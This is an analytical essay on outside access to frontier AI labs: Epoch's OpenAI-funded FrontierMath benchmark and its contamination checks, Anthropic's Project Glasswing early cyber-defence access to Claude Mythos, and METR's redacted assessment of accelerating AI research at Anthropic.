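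Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, far below OpenAI's December score. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) covered the gap for TechRepublic. OpenAI had tested a version that used more computing power than the one it later sold, so Epoch's result neither confirmed nor disproved the December score. It did show that customers would not get the performance OpenAI had advertised. If Epoch had kept the answers to itself, OpenAI could not have scored its own model, and Epoch would have had to confirm the score before anyone announced it.

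The withheld problems provide better evidence about later models. Epoch AI covers GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
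| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI had access to. Running a model from a lab with no access to the problems on both sets would help to rule out that explanation.

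In Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI could study, but Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The Tiers 1–3 test is weak because only 53 solutions were withheld. A rough calculation gives a 95% range of −5 to 25 points for the model's advantage on the problems OpenAI could study. The results make wholesale memorisation unlikely, but they can't exclude a smaller effect.

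This comparison also wouldn't detect a subtler use of the problems, which worried some of the LessWrong commenters. A lab can run a test on many small experimental models and keep whichever training method scores best. The resulting model would be better at mathematics in general, including on problems that nobody at the lab had seen, so its score would reflect real ability. But the benchmark would have helped OpenAI make faster progress, and some contributors had probably joined to warn the world about dangerous capabilities, not to speed them up. Defenders of the arrangement replied that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar set without much delay. That seems likely, given how little FrontierMath cost by a lab's standards.

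The largest known distortion came from errors in the problems, not from cheating. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have gained much on its rivals from the errors or their correction. But its exclusive access may have let the errors go uncorrected for longer, because no other lab could check the answers and object to them.

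### How Epoch changed its terms

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It has since put a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's page, and it reports scores separately for the problems that OpenAI can and can't see.

Epoch also publishes a list of its work for labs, though it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. The list includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. OpenAI appears again for the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, so it both owned the problems and worked with Epoch to correct them. When Epoch considers a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence and whether the results will be public. It also aims to charge at least what industry consultants do, so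 that donations don't subsidise a lab's work. Epoch itself judges whether a project meets these conditions, and outsiders can't check without the contracts. Epoch has made a firmer commitment to disclose sponsorship and data access.

Sponsors can own less of the newer benchmarks. One consists of unsolved research problems, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded its pilot. Epoch writes verifiers for these problems, which are programs that check whether a proposed solution works, and charges for their use. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch undertakes to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". OpenAI is on the 2026 list for this work too, but under these terms a competitor can buy the same access.

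Epoch went further with FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The problems and the testing code are public. Nobody knew the answers when the test was announced, so Epoch had none to sell or withhold. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

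Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and that four other models solved none. In a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a small budgeting error that arose from testing Astra before release. OpenAI had given Epoch early access but had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch measured the model's spending at an older model's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so it had worked with nearly double the intended budget. Epoch recalculated the costs and struck out a third solution, on which Astra had spent $405, and this lowered OpenAI's score.

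However, Epoch did not state in the announcement or the paper who had paid for the computing for its many further attempts with Astra, which cost more than $220,000 in total. Coefficient Giving had granted it $600,000 for computing in July, which would have been enough. But readers would want to know if OpenAI had provided free use of the model.

An open test also becomes less useful as solutions are published. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Later models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch plans to compare them only on problems that were still unsolved at their training cutoff. Keeping problems secret makes a test useful for longer, but the public has to trust whoever holds the answers.

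### What Epoch gained and lost

OpenAI's money gave Epoch a test used across the industry. OpenAI cited GPT-5.2's score of 40.3% on Tiers 1–3 when promoting the model for science and mathematics. Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026, although a competitor owned the problems. Our World in Data, a widely read statistics site, also publishes the scores and notes that OpenAI funded the test and has models among those tested.

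The need for that note is part of what Epoch lost, because readers now have to consider the sponsor before using the number. Several people on LessWrong wrote that they minded the concealment much more than the money, and that they would find it harder to believe Epoch in future. The damage is hard to find among large donors. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million three months after the apology and $22.7 million in October 2026. Bloom's willingness to work with Epoch suggests that it can still recruit good mathematicians, especially as he had previously criticised the use of his own website's problems as an AI benchmark, but the number of others who have declined is unknown.

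Unlike others, Epoch got the money to build the test and, later, early use of models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI got exclusive access to FrontierMath, the reverse of the usual arrangement between a lab and an outside organisation.

OpenAI kept commissioning work from Epoch after the dispute, and Epoch obtained better terms, perhaps because it now had a reputation to protect and a test that labs wanted their models to appear in.

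Unlike OpenAI's safety assessors, Epoch could also publish its results, including the low score for o3, without OpenAI's approval. But for the first six weeks it could not name its sponsor, and outside researchers still can't inspect the problems that OpenAI owns without OpenAI's written consent.

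## Early access for selected companies: Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI used unreleased OpenAI models to measure them. In April 2026, Anthropic offered early access for a more practical purpose through Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

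### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its programming ability made it unusually good at finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

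Anthropic expected other developers to develop similarly capable models soon, and had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing the model. It therefore restricted access to give defenders a head start.

The restriction was also good publicity. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI ranked it above earlier models, but on simulated attacks, which require more than finding flaws. Anthropic could have had both a real safety reason and a commercial one.

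### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the members included the Pentagon.

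Anthropic chose the participants itself. It wanted organisations whose systems make up a large share of what attackers could target, but it published no scoring method. It invited applications only from maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). In June it was a little more specific about the next group, estimating that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

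Participants received access to the model and a share of up to $100 million in usage credits. Divided equally among 50 organisations, that would be up to $2 million each, though the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it sets the price. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

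The obligations were light. Partners were to use the model for defence and to share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

### What participants gained

Anthropic published its first results after about six weeks, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

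Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic sells the model and compiled the results, while Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks sell security services. Mozilla, which gives away its Firefox browser, has less reason to exaggerate. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is probably the best evidence from a participant, because Mozilla counted fixes, not just discoveries.

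The totals were much larger by October. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, which isn't a repair rate because one patch can fix several flaws.

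Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher than reported because only some partners responded to its survey (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The survey produced 33 reports, and organisations classified their findings in different ways (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders*, 2026). About 200 organisations had joined by then, so multiplying by five comes close to assuming that those who didn't respond found as much as those who did. But partners with impressive results were probably more likely to report them.

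The security company VulnCheck was far more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported by November, its public ledger marked only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it too has an interest in the subject. Its comparison is also too harsh, since most of the findings were candidates not yet passed to a maintainer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, developers had fixed 217 of the 5,083 valid flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 4%.

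Even 4% is low, but it is weak evidence about the partners. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reported to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the repair doesn't appear there. The programme may therefore have helped its partner companies a great deal and mostly created work for the volunteers outside it.

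### Those left out

Open-source maintainers needed time more than they needed the model. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34, finding that 19 described no vulnerability and confirming six as real but of low severity. In August Anthropic announced $35 million for open-source security, but it was in Claude credits, which maintainers can use to help write patches but not to pay volunteers to review them.

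Foreign governments and regulators, apart from AISI, had no access to the model at first. Press reports collected in Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* describe emergency responses by central banks and intelligence agencies around the world while a private company decided who could use the model. A central bank outside the programme had to prepare for a tool it couldn't examine, although one of the largest American banks was already using it.

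On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*, the new organisations included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its next Mythos model that blocks riskier cybersecurity work.

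In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a separate product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers received a list of flaws and suggested patches but could not give the model their own instructions. The product reached many more defenders than Glasswing had, with less risk.

Smaller firms and individual researchers had to wait until 6 October to apply for direct access. Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and is open to small security firms, maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for a small group allowed to test systems such as power grids, and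 Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

The tiers make a large practical difference. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, with the safeguards set for different users. An ordinary customer's settings blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, and 34 with Red Team Access. Defense Access isn't meant to allow the offensive work in this test, so its low score shows that the safeguards worked as intended. The results also show that even the best model is of little use for such work without the right access status.

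### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI, by contrast, put GPT-5.5 on general sale in late April with safeguards, and let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 7 May it began a limited preview of a specialised model (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). It then grouped these offers under the name Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as a more open but still controlled alternative to Mythos.

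In August OpenAI divided Daybreak access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds models for more advanced research and testing, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber (Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favours large or well-known defenders, as Anthropic's choice of partners did.

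By October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes looked much alike and shared some members. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists Cisco and Cloudflare, which had Mythos through Glasswing, among OpenAI's partners. A company with access through both labs loses less when one falls behind or withdraws a model.

### How long the lead lasted

The first roughly comparable model that others could buy was probably GPT-5.5, released around 23 April, a little over two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards that could block security work, and in May AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed both GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Many Glasswing partners had also been using Mythos for several weeks before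 the announcement, so their lead was longer than the gap between the public dates.

Two weeks is short even by recent standards. According to Epoch AI, the best model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. That median is the relevant number for a company trying to stay ahead of competitors, because they can buy the next leading model.

For a company worried about attackers, the lag of open models matters more, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Epoch estimates that lag at about four months, and AISI estimates four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. Counting from April 2026, open models would then catch up between August and November. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

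### What a company can repair in the time

A simple example shows how much a head start helps. Suppose a company learns of 400 serious flaws, the number Cloudflare found in about a month, as soon as it gets the model. It spends one week checking them and assigning the work. Each engineer then repairs one flaw at a time, taking two weeks for each, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The company finds no further flaws. These are all assumptions, and the number of engineers is invented.

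The number of repairs is the number of engineers multiplied by the number of complete two-week periods left after the first week, up to 400.

| Lead over others | Repaired by 20 engineers | Repaired by 100 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (announcement to GPT-5.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 weeks (Epoch's median) | 60 (15%) | 300 (75%) |
| 17 weeks (about four months) | 160 (40%) | 400 (100%) |
| 30 weeks (about seven months) | 280 (70%) | 400 (100%) |

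With a seven-week lead, the smaller team would still have 340 serious flaws to fix when others get a similar tool. If the model also wrote the patches, halving the repair time, the team would fix 120 flaws instead of 60. A sensible company would start with the most dangerous flaws, so the first 60 repairs might remove much more than 15% of the risk. But a patch protects customers only after they install it, and the example leaves out that delay.

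The large team gets five times as much from the same seven weeks, so early access is worth most to organisations that already have many engineers. Most of Anthropic's first partners were organisations like this. Choosing them made sense if the aim was to protect as many users as possible quickly, but it also widened the gap between them and smaller firms.

### What outlasts the lead

Flaws that a company repairs during early access stay repaired after competitors get the same model. But the Firefox figures suggest that software checked with one model can still contain flaws that a later model can find. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the browser after Mozilla had already examined it with Opus 4.6, and the next model may find more in software that Mythos Preview has checked.

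The experience partners gained may last longer. They learned to sort thousands of findings and to run checks before releasing new code. Cisco published its method as a specification, so others can now copy part of what it learned. In May, Anthropic also began offering other qualifying customers the tools it had developed with partners. Staff who have already handled so many findings should still be faster the next time, though nobody has measured by how much.

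The longest-lasting advantage is probably a place in the next programme. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access in October without a new review for the models they already used, while newcomers had to apply. Anthropic has also been working with security companies among its partners to build Mythos 5 into products they sell, which has made early access for defence a source of income for those companies.

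Unlike other organisations, participants had a stronger model weeks before a rough equivalent went on sale, and credits to run it on a large scale. Once the credits ran out, though, early access cost more than later access. By November, vetted organisations could use the successor model, Mythos 5.2, from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the rate set for the first participants (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

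The tie survived several new models and the merger of the programme, but a US export-control order interrupted it during the summer, forcing Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations". A foreign partner's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

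Participants could repair their own systems immediately, without asking permission, which gave them more freedom to act than METR had with its early knowledge of GPT-5. Publishing was more restricted at first. Anthropic said that partners had asked for confidentiality and that their agreements included it (ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). Anthropic loosened the terms in May, and Quartz (2026) reported that partners could share findings, tools and code with regulators and the public at their own discretion, subject to the usual rules on responsible disclosure. A company may still prefer not to disclose flaws in its own products.

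## Working inside the company: METR at Anthropic in 2026

Project Glasswing let companies use an unreleased model. METR had spent four years testing models and reviewing safety arguments, and it wanted to study Anthropic itself, particularly how much the company's AI was speeding up the development of better AI.

METR had two separate arrangements with Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Under the first, METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Under the second, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff get access much like an employee's. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the assessment began well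 before the company promised to take in embedded evaluators and is separate from that promise.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

If AI does a growing share of AI research, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Outsiders can follow a lab's releases but can't see most of its research. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything, such as a shortage of data or computing power, was likely to slow it down.

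METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no money, and it used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length METR's summary of what it saw at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, the computing power used in different kinds of training, and a forecast of how a future model would perform. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It held about 15 interviews on an agreed range of subjects, which excluded the most sensitive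 ones. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believed that nobody else at the company knew more than these two about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

Anthropic could refuse METR's requests, and refused a few. METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic for their benchmark scores. To pass off false scores, Anthropic would have had to make them consistent with a lot of other data and with what about 15 people said in interviews, which is harder than deceiving METR on a questionnaire. METR could still have missed an honest mistake in how Anthropic ran a benchmark.

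Anthropic also withdrew one part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have been valuable because that division is a better guide to a company's priorities than its public statements.

### The estimate of twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. METR was very uncertain about the number and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

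The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put these models on the same timeline as the public ones. It found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a passage quoted by NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that "Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before that.

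The interval reflects possible error in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions, such as the spread of difficulty among the benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR did not settle which explanation is right. The difference is large, since 1.4 means that a year brings about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace and 1.9 means about 23.

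METR listed other reasons its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast, and AECI favours tasks that are easy to check. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. The best models were also getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

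The team's overall judgement also drew on interviews, surveys and evidence that Anthropic later removed from the report. Readers who have seen only the public version have good reason to be less sure of "about twice" than METR is.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit to AI.

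If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by roughly 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The true multiple could be higher, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period.

Anthropic's employees reported far bigger gains. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had noted in its May review that its own research shows how badly people answer such questions.

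Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Researchers who can prepare ten experiments in a day still have to wait for computers to run them, and most of the ideas may be bad. One researcher did say, however, that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try many more.

Nearly all of this is AI helping people to do research. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life". METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

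### What the public could have known

Anthropic gave its own account of the subject in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August while METR was starting work. The 186-page report covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's public claim that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but a security blogger who read the whole report thought the company did so with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

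Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

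METR also published a companion review of the August report on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

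Anthropic's public wording was not plainly false, because it compared the company's research with what the same staff would achieve without AI, whereas METR's headline number compares the present pace with the past. The rough calculation above, using METR's own October figures, gives about 1.7 for Anthropic's comparison, which is below 2. METR's complaint is stronger as a point about emphasis, since Anthropic told the public that it was below the line although it told METR that it might be above it.

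Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5, and its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, later in the autumn, gave 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

| When | Estimate | Who could see it at the time |
|---|---|---|
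| July | More than 2, for the output of one researcher (Kwa) | Anyone |
| August | Less than 2 (public Risk Report) | Anyone |
| August | Just below 2, plausibly above (private Risk Report) | Anthropic and METR |
| September | At least 1.5 (Opus 5.5 system card) | Anyone |
| Autumn | 1.7 (Haiku 5.5 system card) | Anyone |
| 5 November | About 2; 1.9 on AECI (METR) | Anyone, without most of the evidence |

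For the first row, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was worth as much as before, he applied standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagreed. The estimate also covers a researcher's output, which is not the same as the pace at which models improve. Other outsiders had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

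The unreleased models added more than the step from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. METR calls the recent ones Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the acceleration was visible only with the internal models included.

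Public information lagged inside information by about twelve weeks. Anthropic said publicly on 14 August that it was "not yet" twice as fast, and the public learned on 5 November that the company had privately thought a doubling plausible. That lag of 2.7 months is close to Shlegeris's guess that inside information is worth 2.5 months, though one case can't confirm the guess. The lag was longer for the models themselves. Model 2 had finished training by the end of July and was still unreleased more than three months later, whereas METR's lead on GPT-5 in 2025 was 28 days. There is no date by which the public will learn most of what METR learned about the causes of the acceleration.

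Mowshowitz would put the gap lower. He argued that the finding should have surprised nobody, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same for months and a chart of how much research Claude was leading pointed the same way. He has a point about the direction of the change, but METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power made one unlikely. Most of the team changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence. A lab has commercial reasons to say its models are improving quickly, so confirmation from people who had doubted it provides evidence that the lab's own statement does not.

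### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public, and it removed, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Under its own transparency policy, published on 14 October, it could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

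METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, by contrast, METR had found the redactions small and justified.

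METR thought the redactions left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This mattered more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Readers had to trust METR to weigh conflicting evidence as well as report it, even though its own staff did not fully agree and nobody outside could repeat the exercise.

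Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish was more open about the commercial concerns. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing the question.

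Anthropic's argument is reasonable for some of the material. A competitor could use an estimate of how much each algorithmic change had helped, and faster progress at several labs is worse for safety than faster progress at one. The argument is less persuasive for broad measures, which show how fast Anthropic is progressing but not how. Only Anthropic and METR know how much of the material is of each kind. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Anthropic also had more reason than usual to protect commercial secrets, because it was planning to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever.

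Critics of the redactions differ over how much to blame the company. Brinsa objected mainly to how little the public gets to see and how late. He argued that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions if the report could not have appeared without them. He also repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. This would meet most of McCandlish's objection, because lawmakers or a government institute could check METR's reasoning without revealing it to competitors, provided they kept it secret.

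METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, but the same pressure applies to every later report, and readers can't tell when an evaluator has left a criticism out.

### Employee-level access for six people

The second arrangement came from a public promise. On 12 September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that labs take in outside evaluators, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the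 call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

Trump preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The voluntary accord has no legal force, so an evaluator could not use it to make a lab open its records.

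Anthropic announced its own three-tier arrangement on 15 October. The six METR staff are above the lowest tier, so they can publish without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can still remove confidential material.

METR published work under several sets of terms within a few weeks that autumn, so the terms can be compared. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examined the company's claims about models that might act against their developers' wishes. METR had agreed to that review before the October announcement, so the older and stricter terms applied.

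| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section (20 October) | The internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
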